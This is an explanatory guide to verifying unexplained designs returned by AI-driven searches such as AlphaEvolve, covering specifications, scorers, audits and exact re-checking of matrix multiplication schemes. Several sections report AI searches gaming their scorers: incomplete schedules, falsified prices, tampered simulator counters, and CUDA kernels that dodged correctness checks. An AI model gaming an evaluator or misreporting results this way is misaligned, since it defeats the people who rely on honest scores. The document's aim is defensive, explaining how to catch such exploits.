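# How to verify designs produced by long automated searches that give no reasons

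## What an unexplained design search hands back

A design search is a computer procedure that finds a design by trying a great many candidates. An engineer or mathematician specifies what the design has to do and supplies a program that scores any proposal. The computer then generates proposals, keeps those with the best scores and builds the next ones from them. Hours or weeks later it returns a circuit, an algorithm, a molecule or an arrangement of spheres. Usually it returns only the design, so nobody can explain why a part sits where it does, as a human designer could.

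These searches often return good results. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a search system built on language models. The announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports trials on over 50 open mathematical problems, in which the system matched the best known answer in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. The operator, meaning the person or team who decides whether to use such a result, has to do so without the explanation that would normally support the decision.

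### One search loop, step by step

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the loop with a small problem. The aim is to build a graph by joining pairs of 50 points with as many lines, called edges, as possible, without forming a triangle or a closed circuit of four edges (a four-cycle). This is the specification, the written statement of what the design must and must not do. The operator turns it into a scorer, a program that counts the edges and subtracts a penalty for every triangle and four-cycle. The search starts from a random graph, its first candidate. It adds or removes an edge, scores the new graph, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats until no small change helps. The final graph is the returned candidate.

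None of these steps produces a reason. The scorer outputs a number, and the selection step keeps a change if its number is larger than the previous one.

Evolutionary search runs the same loop with a population of candidates, and makes new ones by altering or combining those with better scores. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a program learning by repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a design task, the program might place components one at a time and receive the finished design's score as its reward. Inverse design starts from the behaviour the operator wants and works back to a shape. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface*, for example, fixes a target frequency response, searches the circuit parameters with an algorithm, and uses a trained neural network (a surrogate model)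 to evaluate each candidate quickly. In program search driven by language models, the loop's candidates are programs, and a language model alters them.

### AlphaEvolve and its two modes

AlphaEvolve belongs to this last family. The operator gives it a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program that is typically naive, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). One component assembles a prompt, Google's Gemini language models write changed versions of earlier programs, the evaluation function runs and scores them, and a database stores the results and determines which programs go into later prompts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes this selection as a ranking that balances performance against diversity in traits such as program length,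 which keeps one early success from crowding out other programs. A run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for an object, such as the 50-point graph, rather than taking the more obvious approach of evolving programs that print one. Calling a language model takes far longer than adding an edge, so plain brute-force search has a large advantage wherever scoring is fast. In what they call *search mode*, each evolved program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it reaches in that time. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates. Broad exploration may work well early on and fine, problem-specific repairs may work well later, so the final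 object often comes from several programs run in sequence, each starting from the best object found before it.

In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve searches for a single program that solves the problem at every size, and scores it over a range of sizes. It used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets. In a grid of p × p × p points where arithmetic wraps round at the prime p, a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve produced an explicit recipe for a Kakeya set with at most ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points, for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. At p = 5, that is at most 53 of the 125 points. A mathematician can read the recipe, whereas the programs from search mode are hard to read. But the recipe is harder to check than a search-mode result, which is one finite object. It has to work for infinitely many primes, and the scorer had run on only some of them, so the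 rest needed a proof.

### Three senses of "opaque"

When people call such results opaque, they can mean at least three things: they cannot follow the search, they cannot read the design, or they have no explanation of why it works.

A search can be hard to understand even when the operator has a record of every step. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems, including 10,672 distinct programs with their prompts and scores. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code that the search added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The researchers also picked 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never produced the same program again, and the typical replay had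 0.76 of the original score. These were short runs of 100 iterations, and the chain of ancestors from the starting program to the winner was shorter still, with a median of six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming contests. An operator could read all six edits and learn which ones raised the score, but not why they did.

A design is opaque if an expert cannot tell how it works by inspecting it. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) generate arbitrarily shaped structures for high-frequency radio chips in minutes. Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton engineer whose group did the work, says of these structures in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The layout is fully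 specified and a factory can build it, but an expert cannot point to one region and say what it is for. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the evolved programs are hard to interpret, but the object they find is an ordinary list of points or edges that anyone can study separately. Terence Tao, who co-wrote Georgiev's paper, wrote a further paper based on one such object.

Reasons can be missing even when the design is easy to read. One of the mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy", and inspecting the configuration cannot settle that. Surprise is much weaker evidence that reasons are missing. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist Jeff Dean calls one proposed circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chips. The remark,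 which comes from a promotional page, means that engineers did not expect the circuit, but they may have understood it perfectly well once they had it.

Some searches return designs that people can understand. The rule AlphaEvolve found for Borg, the software that distributes work across Google's data centres, is short code that engineers can read and debug.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

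An unexplained design is useful to an operator mainly when checking it is easier than finding it, and often it is much easier. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* and gives the example of sudoku, where checking a solution takes much less time than finding one.

The 50-point graph shows how large the gap can be. Fifty points form 1,225 pairs, and each pair is either joined or not, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible graphs, a number with 369 digits. To check one returned graph, a program goes through the 1,225 pairs and counts the common neighbours of each. If a joined pair has a common neighbour, the graph contains a triangle. If any pair has two common neighbours, the graph contains a four-cycle. A laptop finishes this in well under a second, and the check does not depend on where the graph came from.

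It shows that the graph works. Whether a better one exists is a separate matter, because that is a statement about all the other graphs. Here a short argument happens to settle it. Write d(v) for the number of edges at point v and e for the total number of edges, so that the d(v) add up to 2e. Any two edges that meet at v give a pair of points with v as a common neighbour. Joined pairs have no common neighbour and the remaining pairs have at most one, so

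Σ d(v)(d(v) − 1)/2 ≤ 1225 − e,

which rearranges to Σ d(v)² ≤ 2450. A sum of 50 squares with a fixed total is smallest when all the terms are equal, so the left side is at least (2e)²/50, and it follows that e ≤ 175. A known graph, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has exactly 175 edges. The operator who gets it back can stop.

Most problems offer no such argument. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, and in 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Anyone can confirm it by checking that each sphere touches the central one and computing the 175,528 distances between pairs of outer spheres. The result is a lower bound, which leaves open whether 594 would fit. Georgiev and colleagues state that their tool looks for good examples and does not prove bounds that hold for all possible examples.

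A search that has stopped improving may still have much left to find. On a problem about small sets in a finite plane of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then ran it again, adding a remark that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2), and it eventually found sets of that kind. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numerical constants, using 24 calls to the scorer for each. In 13 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best score of the entire run.

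Quick checks fail in other ways too. They work for the graph because it is a single finite object. A sorting program has to handle every list it might be given, and no number of test runs can cover them all. Other properties, such as how a part wears or how well a rule works when the workload changes, can't be checked at delivery, and only use gives evidence about them. The Borg rule had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind reported that it recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. That is evidence from use, but it concerns a rule that engineers could read from the start.

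### Two questions

Suppose the operator of the graph search had forgotten to forbid four-cycles. The best graph would then be two groups of 25 points, with every point joined to all the points in the other group. It has 625 edges and no triangles, and it passes an exact check of everything in the specification, but it is useless to her. That check was what engineers call verification, which tests whether a design meets its specification. Testing whether the specification describes what the operator wanted is called validation. Every check of a returned design does one or the other, and a very strong result on one is easy to mistake for a result on both.

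A search selects for whatever raises the score, so the wording of its specification matters more than usual. Dharna and colleagues write that machine learning methods "often give you what you asked for but not what you wanted". Their example is a cleaning robot told to minimise visible clutter, which could learn to hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. A scorer exploit is a candidate that scores well because of a gap in the scorer, without doing the task.

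Mathematicians face this problem too, even though they state problems precisely for a living. The 11 whom Bäuerle and colleagues followed for three months created more than 2,300 experiments, and they rarely ran just one for a given problem. They launched a version, watched where the search went, and rewrote the objective. One of them needed a set of hyperplanes (flat cuts through a high-dimensional shape) that would slice every edge of the shape. Counting only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would have provided more, but the mathematician pointed out that the 99% case of this problem is very different from the 100% case. The search needed a score that differed from the precise statement of the problem, and somebody had to manage that difference.

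Missing reasons do harm mostly by making it harder to notice when a design is based on a misreading of the brief. A human designer who has misread the brief tends to reveal the mistake when explaining the design. Without an explanation, the operator has to look for the mistake herself.

Four kinds of evidence can help verify a design. Exact calculation evaluates the required property on the returned object without rounding, for example by counting the common neighbours of pairs of vertices in a graph. Proof derives the property from the design's definition, so it can cover infinitely many cases, and a small program can check its steps. Testing runs the design on chosen cases, and supports conclusions about other cases only as far as they resemble the chosen ones. Physical measurement of a built copy can expose an error in the simulation that produced the design's score. Calculation and proof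 check only properties that someone has specified, whereas a test or measurement sometimes reveals behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid.

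## Writing the requirement and the scorer before the search

An operator wants an automated search to find a better order for running 300 database transactions. Transactions that touch the same record hold each other up, so a good order spaces them out and the batch finishes sooner. She would need to tell the search that the schedule must include all 300 transactions, which an engineer would understand without being told. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) audited searches on this task and found that the highest-scoring program had scheduled 3 of the 300.

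Such gaps are cheapest to find before the search starts, when nobody yet has a high score to be pleased with.

### From requirements to an acceptance test

The operator begins by listing everything a human designer would take for granted, usually including completeness and the conditions in which the design has to work. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, ran searches on two versions of transaction scheduling. In the online version, the scheduler has to decide quickly, cannot revise an order it has committed to, and can only predict which records will be busy. In the offline version, it has the whole batch in advance. The online search did no better than a published method, which the language model had probably seen in training. The offline search found a scheduler that finished the batch in 34% less time than that method. If an operator's database works online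 but the requirement doesn't say so, the search could return the offline scheduler with an excellent score.

The same paper uses 420 traces, classified by a language model, to catalogue failures. The catalogue is useful for drawing up the list. It includes programs that ignore response-time limits and programs hard-coded for the workloads in the scorer.

She then turns each requirement into a check that a program can run. "All transactions are in the schedule" becomes "each of the 300 identifiers appears exactly once". Counting 300 entries would not be enough, because a schedule could repeat one quick transaction 300 times. Some requirements, such as whether the team can maintain the code, have no automatic check, so she writes down who will judge them and when.

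Next she fixes the baseline, a choice that can matter a good deal. Cloud providers sell "spot" machines at a large discount but can take them back at any moment, so a job with a deadline needs a rule for when to use them. The best published rule is Uniform Progress. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, due to appear at the EuroSys conference in April 2027) compared it with a simple greedy rule on 21,600 cases. Uniform Progress saved money on average, but it cost more than the greedy rule in 52% of the cases. An operator who compares a new rule only with Uniform Progress could miss that the greedy rule suits her own jobs better.

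The search does not have to start from the baseline. *Let the Barbarians In*, a follow-up paper by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports better spot-machine rules from searches that started with the greedy rule than from those that started with Uniform Progress, which seemed to confine the search to small variations. On another task, a search that started from a very simple program made no progress.

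The operator also holds back test cases from the search. For the spot-machine task, Cheng and colleagues gave the search 30% of the recorded workloads and reported results on the full set, while Dwivedula and colleagues gave it 5%. In both papers the full set includes the cases used in the search, so neither result is a strict held-out test, although a 5% overlap can hardly matter much. Reporting only on the cases the search did not use is cleaner. The number of held-back cases also limits how small an improvement she can detect.

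Feedback on individual cases can harm a search as well as help it. When Cheng and colleagues showed their search only the total cost, it found a rule that cut costs by 7.7%. Showing it the five worst scenarios raised the saving to 13.0%, but showing it a full breakdown of every workload lowered the saving to 10.2%, which they attributed to overfitting. The search should get no feedback from the held-back cases.

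The acceptance test consists of the checks, the baseline, the held-back cases and the margin of improvement she requires. She freezes it by keeping a dated copy where the search can neither read nor change it. If she later discovers that a requirement was wrong or missing, she changes the test openly and runs the new version on everything she has already judged, including the baseline.

### Why the scorer has to be a different program

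The acceptance test returns pass or fail, and early in a search almost every candidate fails. If all the failures get the same score, the selection step cannot favor the candidates that came closest to passing. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, therefore recommends partial credit. A program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs with no score. The guide recommends a soft penalty even for absolute limits, so that the penalty shrinks as a candidate gets closer to meeting the limit.

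The guide divides a scorer's work into three tiers. Tier 1 checks whether the code can run and whether it should, which covers syntax, compilation and security rules. (The guide calls this "validation", but it is unrelated to validating the specification.) Tier 2 tests correctness and constraints, and allows partial credit. Tier 3 measures performance. Code that fails tier 1 gets a score such as −10,000, and AlphaEvolve ignores it.

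Failed candidates can be worth keeping. In one run that Cheng and colleagues describe, a program for reordering tables hit the 600-second time limit. A repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

But a soft penalty needs a weight, and nobody knows the right weight in advance. The three-transaction program in the IBM audit scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400. If the operator had subtracted 50 points for each missing transaction, the exploit would have lost 297 × 50 = 14,850 points and still won with 6,427. The break-even penalty is about 57 points, which she could have calculated only after seeing the exploit. A penalty of 60 would have cut the exploit's score to 3,457 and beaten it, but a schedule that omits one transaction would still win if the omission gained more than 60 points. The acceptance test needs no weight because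 it rejects any schedule that completes fewer than all 300 transactions.

The separation also keeps the acceptance test independent. If the search receives the test's verdicts, it starts to select for designs that pass the test, including any that pass only because of a gap in it. The test then becomes a second scorer, and the operator has no independent check.

Partial credit is advisable but not essential. Of the three open-source search systems that Cheng and colleagues compared, ShinkaEvolve lets only correct programs become parents, whereas OpenEvolve has no such rule. Over 20 combinations of task and language model, OpenEvolve had the best result in nine and ShinkaEvolve in eight. The systems differ in many other ways, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of the rule, but a search can evidently still do well with it. An operator worried about exploits can therefore be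 stricter than the guide suggests.

### The IBM audit

Oved and colleagues at IBM Research published their audit in October 2026. It covers 600 logged runs, 40 for each pairing of five tasks with three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). In each run, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote programs over 200 iterations. Besides transaction scheduling, the tasks include Cloudcast, which plans how to copy data cheaply between clouds, and PRISM, which schedules requests to servers that run language models. The two mathematical tasks are packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

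For comparison, the researchers had the same model write 8,000 programs per task independently, each from the task description alone. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best score expected from this sampling.

That was the program that placed three transactions. The scorer measured throughput. Cheng and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the task, treat maximising throughput as equivalent to minimising total running time, which is true only if the number of transactions stays the same.

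Oved and colleagues found a way to look for such programs with about six executions per run instead of 200. They went through each run in order, re-executed a program only if its score would have set a new record, and counted the transactions in its schedule. Excluding incomplete schedules lowered AdaEvolve's ratio from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's ratio stayed at 1.04 because the best program in each of its 40 runs had placed every transaction.

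The table shows what each scorer accepted, and how many of the runs they checked had such a program as their winner.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs with such a winner | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | ratio falls from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | no data sent | 2 of 113 | under 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | false transfer prices | 2 of 113 | ratio falls from 1.08 to 1.05 |
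| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | none, as a separate check had already excluded them |
| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |
| Heilbronn | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |

Three runs out of 120 is a small share, but an operator who launches many runs keeps the highest-scoring program, which may be an exploit. An exploit also spreads within a run, because a candidate with a very high score becomes the parent of many others. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 top-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, so taking the runner-up would not have helped. Over a third of all candidates in that run had the exploit's score.

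Re-execution missed one exploit. The Cloudcast simulator calculated the cost of each plan from connection prices that the plan itself supplied, instead of looking them up in the network description. A program could therefore deliver all its data but supply false prices. Running it again gave the same false cost, because re-execution tests only whether a score is repeatable. The researchers found the exploit only when they compared the plan with the original network.

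A clean result with one language model also does not show that a scorer will be reliable with another. When the researchers repeated the three systems tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 transaction-scheduling winners they checked were complete, but three Cloudcast winners misreported their prices.

The audit's title refers to a separate problem with the same comparisons, which is that evolution uses about six times as many tokens (the word fragments in which model use is measured) as independent sampling, on average. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of candidates. But a prompt in an evolutionary search contains the current program and some earlier ones, so each candidate takes 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, against 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With equal tokens and the exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of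 task and method and narrowly lost in one. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution won by 23 to 28%.

The comparison leans towards sampling because it stops at 28 to 48 million tokens, where the independent samples run out. By then sampling had nearly levelled off, while evolution was still improving. The margin also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by 30% on average over the three systems tasks, and by more than 50% on Cloudcast, so the narrow margins hold for one model at one budget. A batch of independent samples with the same token budget is still a baseline worth fixing in advance, because the operator can use it to check whether a long search improves results on her task.

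### Load balancers and caches

The "Barbarians" papers argue that computer systems suit automated search because their results are easy to verify. They correctly note that it is easy to check whether a load balancer has scheduled every task. Yet their own searches found gaps where nobody had written such a check, even though it would have been easy to write.

Their load-balancing task concerns language models made up of many sub-networks, called experts. Heavily used experts need copies on several processors, and the load balancer decides how many copies to make and where to put them. One candidate balanced the load extremely well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, so Cheng and colleagues added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. On Cloudcast, a candidate cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. The team reported this in December 2025, and ten months later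 the scorer in the IBM audit still accepted plans that sent no data at all.

Dwivedula and colleagues ran an evolutionary search for 50 iterations, with Claude Opus 4.5 writing eviction rules for a cache simulator. A cache keeps recently used items in fast memory, and an eviction rule decides what to discard when it is full. Several of the rules, including the best one, declared 16 bytes of bookkeeping per item but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the declared figure to decide whether another item would fit, so it let in more items than the cache could hold and overstated how often a requested item would be found there. After the researchers corrected the figures by hand, the best rule still beat simple first-in-first-out eviction by between 1.2% and 13.66%, depending on the workload.

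They also let a coding agent edit the simulator's code directly, ten times. Four of the ten rules it produced changed internal counters that they should only have read. Another contained a double free, an error in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice, and none of the tests triggered it.

Dwivedula and colleagues class the false byte counts as integration faults, and the model may have miscounted. Whether the error was intentional makes no difference to the operator. In November 2025 the US standards agency NIST took the same view of tests of AI models, writing that a measurement fails when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent.

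### The CUDA kernel episode of February 2025

A search for faster graphics-processor code had already failed publicly in this way. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a search system that translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia graphics processors. The system then evolved faster versions of these kernels. Sakana AI reported speedups of up to 381 times and released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was only 1.34 times, and a gap that wide is reason enough to check the maximum closely.

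Outside analysts could not confirm Sakana AI's performance claims for its AI CUDA Engineer. Later that month, the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Hackster, 2025).

*KernelBench v0.1*, by the Stanford lab Scaling Intelligence, which built a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, describes one such exploit. The evaluation code runs a reference version, which leaves the right answer in memory, then runs the candidate and reads its output from the same place. A kernel that does nothing therefore passes and runs very fast. In another exploit, the kernel does its work in one processing queue while the scorer times a different one. *Kevin (2025)*, on a model trained by reinforcement learning to write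 kernels, reports a simpler exploit in which the model copied the reference version and submitted it.

The tasks also had gaps. The evaluation group METR filtered out 43 of them, including some whose required calculation always gives the same result. A kernel that returns that constant is correct for every input, so input testing cannot catch it.

Sakana AI's researchers then rebuilt their evaluation. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which tests each kernel on several input configurations and starting states, times it in more than one way, and examines it with profiling tools. The researchers also ran their improved search on 200 of the old Stanford tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it dropped to 1.49 once they removed the flawed tasks, where some kernels had shown false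 speedups of 50 to 120 times. On their new tasks, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, which is a useful gain but far below 381 times.

### What each defence catches and what it misses

Before starting the search, the operator can run worthless candidates through the scorer, such as an empty schedule, a schedule with three transactions, a kernel that does nothing, a program that prints a constant, and a copy of the reference. None should score near the baseline. She should also run the baseline itself to check that it gets the score she expects. These checks take almost no effort, and they would have exposed the transaction-scheduling gap and the do-nothing kernel. But they cover only the tricks she can think of, and few people would have thought to submit a complete and sensible Cloudcast plan with false prices. She should add every exploit found later to the set of test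 candidates.

False prices need a different remedy. The scorer should recompute every value that counts towards the score, so it should look up the connection prices itself and measure the memory that a cache rule uses. Google Cloud similarly tells users to calculate scores in their own evaluation code and never to have a language model do the arithmetic. In the IBM audit, the circle-packing and Heilbronn scorers checked the submitted points themselves, and the auditors found no invalid winner in 240 runs. Even then, the scorer has to allow for rounding, and a search can exploit a loose tolerance. Recomputing also doesn't make up for a missing requirement, because a scorer that correctly recomputes the throughput of three transactions will still give them a higher score than 300 transactions.

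Isolation protects the scorer from tampering. The candidate runs as a separate process with its own cleared memory, it cannot write to the scorer's files or counters, and the scorer measures the time. This would have stopped the do-nothing kernel, which passed because it shared memory with the right answer, and the cache rules that altered the simulator's counters. The three-transaction schedule was an ordinary output that the scorer rewarded without any tampering, so isolation would not have stopped it. Isolation is harder when the scorer is a physical measurement, because a candidate can use anything in its surroundings.

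Oved and colleagues recommend logging each candidate's coverage, meaning how much of the task it completed. They write that nothing would have needed re-executing if the scorers had stored that number. PRISM's logs did contain it, so the check on PRISM could exclude 22 winners that served 2% of requests. The scorer must measure coverage itself, because a candidate that reports its own coverage can misreport that too. Logging coverage would not expose the Cloudcast plans with false prices, because they delivered all their data.

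Arithmetic can sometimes show that a score is impossible. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 processor. The multiplication takes 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion, and the processor can do at most 990 trillion a second, so it needs about 0.14 milliseconds even at full speed. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. A kernel timed at less than 0.14 milliseconds has not done the multiplication. The limit of 175 edges on the 50-point graph works in the same way, since a score of 180 would prove that the scorer was broken. But a bound catches only exploits that push the score past it. If a kernel starts at a tenth of the processor's limit, a false twofold speedup stays within the bound and is not caught.

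Lange and colleagues also use language models as reviewers. Three of them check each new kernel for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong results, and they judged correctly in 82%, 80% and 73% of cases. The evidence is limited because the researchers tuned each reviewer on only 30 kernels. The reviewers are reliable enough to help decide which kernels to test first, but far too unreliable to serve as an acceptance test.

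None of these defences stops every exploit. The Stanford group reports that whenever it patches the known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. It advises people to read any output with a very high score, regardless of the results of the automatic checks.

### Limiting what the search may edit

Another approach is to make it impossible for the search to break certain requirements. In the simplest version, the operator marks one section of the program as editable and keeps the rest fixed. Cheng and colleagues ran several searches, including one for ways to place models across processors, in which the language model could rewrite the whole file. It deleted the variable that held the processors' memory limit. This caused an error, but the program caught it and continued without a limit. If edits had been confined to a marked section, the limit would have stayed in place.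 The researchers found that rewriting whole files led to more exploits and subtler ones.

Vulcan, the system of Dwivedula and colleagues, goes much further. An engineer writes the surrounding program, and the search fills in only a small decision function. The function either turns the state of the system into a number, such as how many servers to run, or scores each item in a set so that the program can rank the items and, say, evict the lowest. It cannot store anything between calls. If it needs a history, such as how often spot machines were available recently, it gets one from a library of ready-made statistics that engineers have reviewed.

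The search has to write this function in Anvil, a cut-down language with no pointers, arrays, memory allocation, recursion or unbounded loops. Without pointers and arrays, a function cannot read or write the wrong part of memory. Without allocation, it cannot use more and more memory over time, or contain a double free like the one the cache tests missed. Without recursion or unbounded loops, it must eventually finish. These properties hold for every program the Anvil compiler accepts, including untested ones.

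The guarantee depends on Vulcan's library and the Anvil compiler, each about 3,500 lines, and the operator has to trust both. The guarantee covers only safe execution, so an Anvil function can still be a terrible eviction rule. If the scorer ignores incomplete work, an Anvil function can exploit that just as any other program can. Vulcan does rule out the false byte counts, because the function no longer does its own bookkeeping.

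People worry that restrictions may exclude the best designs, and Dwivedula and colleagues show that this can happen. In one experiment, a standard rule first picked eight items that the cache might discard, and the search could write only the function that chose among them. This eliminated the integration faults and most of the benefit. When the standard rule was least-recently-used, the evolved version beat first-in-first-out by 0.05% to 7.76%, while plain least-recently-used, without a search, beat it by 0.04% to 7.53%. With first-in-first-out as the standard rule, the gain was at most 0.19%. The unrestricted search had reached 13.66%.

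Yet restricting the search does not seem to have hurt the results on the spot-machine task. Given the same 100 iterations, Vulcan found a rule that saved 1.7 times as much as the one from an unrestricted search. The researchers suggest that a smaller space is quicker to explore, though this is only one task, and they were testing their own system. The library of statistics was essential, since the savings fell to well under half when the search had only the latest value of each measurement. Vulcan's full rule moves to regular machines sooner when spot machines are scarce, for instance when they have been available less than 35% of the time. Any such rule needs a record of past availability. So a narrow interface can work well if it provides the information a good design needs.

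The operator cannot know beforehand what that information is, as the load balancer illustrates. The fastest version that Cheng and colleagues report ran 13 times as fast as a proprietary one from a leading AI laboratory. It sorts the experts by load and assigns them to the processors in a zigzag, first to last and then last to first. Anvil could express that rule, which is simple arithmetic on each expert's position in the list. But much of the speed came from applying the rule to whole arrays at once, which Anvil cannot do because it has no arrays.

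It makes sense to restrict the search most tightly where a violation would be serious and tests are likely to miss it, as with memory errors or access to the simulator's own records. Where an exact check is easy to run, as with counting transactions, the operator can leave the search unrestricted and rely on the check. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits to a marked section and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. If the operator widens the editable part, she should first rerun the worthless candidates and add some that tamper with the newly editable lines.

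## Re-checking a returned object by exact calculation

When the search ends, the operator has a candidate and a score. She ignores the score, because a candidate that exploits a flaw in the scorer would also score well, and recalculates the required property from the candidate itself. As with the 50-point graph, she needs only the candidate and its specification, however the search found it.

### The equations behind a multiplication scheme

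The product of two 2×2 matrices, A and B, is a third matrix, C. Its top-right entry, for example, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the ordinary method takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out in full. Two of the seven products are

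p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂,

and their sum is c₁₂, because the unwanted term a₁₁b₂₂ cancels:

p₁ + p₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

A matrix multiplication scheme is any recipe of this kind. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B, and each entry of C is a weighted sum of the products. The whole scheme therefore consists of three tables of weights. Write u(a) for the weight of an entry a in a given product, v(b) for the weight of an entry b, and w(c) for the weight of that product in an output entry c. The scheme is correct if, for every choice of a, b and c,

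Σ u(a) v(b) w(c) = 1 if the term ab belongs in c, and 0 if it does not,

where the sum runs over all the products.

Each 2×2 matrix has four entries, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equations, eight of them with a 1 on the right and the rest with a 0. For example, the term a₁₂b₂₂ belongs in c₁₂. Only p₂ contributes to it, giving 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The term a₁₁b₂₂ does not belong in c₁₂. It gets 1 × (−1) × 1 from p₁ and 1 × 1 × 1 from p₂, which add up to 0. A person can check the other 62 equations the same way by hand.

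Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two large matrices, a program can cut each into four blocks, apply Strassen's scheme to the blocks, and apply it again inside each block product. The work then grows roughly as n^2.81 for n × n matrices, instead of n³ with the ordinary method.

Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve returned a scheme with 48. A 4×4 matrix has 16 entries, so the scheme must satisfy 16³ = 4,096 equations, each a sum of 48 terms. A laptop can compute all 196,608 terms almost instantly. If every equation holds, the scheme is correct for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

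The operator has to check the equations in the kind of arithmetic she will use. One scheme uses only 47 multiplications but works only in characteristic 2, an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. An equation whose terms should sum to 0 but come to 2 holds in that arithmetic and fails with ordinary numbers.

AlphaEvolve's scheme had complex numbers among its weights, a nuisance for anyone who multiplies real matrices. Dumas and colleagues, in a paper they first posted in June 2025, got rid of them. They relied on the identity

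(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W,

which holds for any invertible matrices U, V and W. One can transform the inputs, multiply them with the old scheme, and undo the transformation at the end. Absorbing these steps into the weights gives a new scheme that is also correct and has the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found U, V and W for which every weight came out rational. Their scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2.

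A correct table of weights does not guarantee a correct program. The program for a later version of the scheme has 284 additions and shifts besides its 48 multiplications, and one wrong sign would make it incorrect. The operator can check the program directly by running it on every pair of matrices A and B that each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. There are 16 × 16 = 256 such pairs, each with 16 output entries. The 4,096 outputs are the left-hand sides of the 4,096 equations, so these 256 exact runs are enough to check the program for every possible input. This works only if the program takes weighted sums of the entries, multiplies them, and takes weighted sums of the products. The code has no branches or loops, so she can confirm this by reading it.

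### Exactly correct schemes can still lose precision

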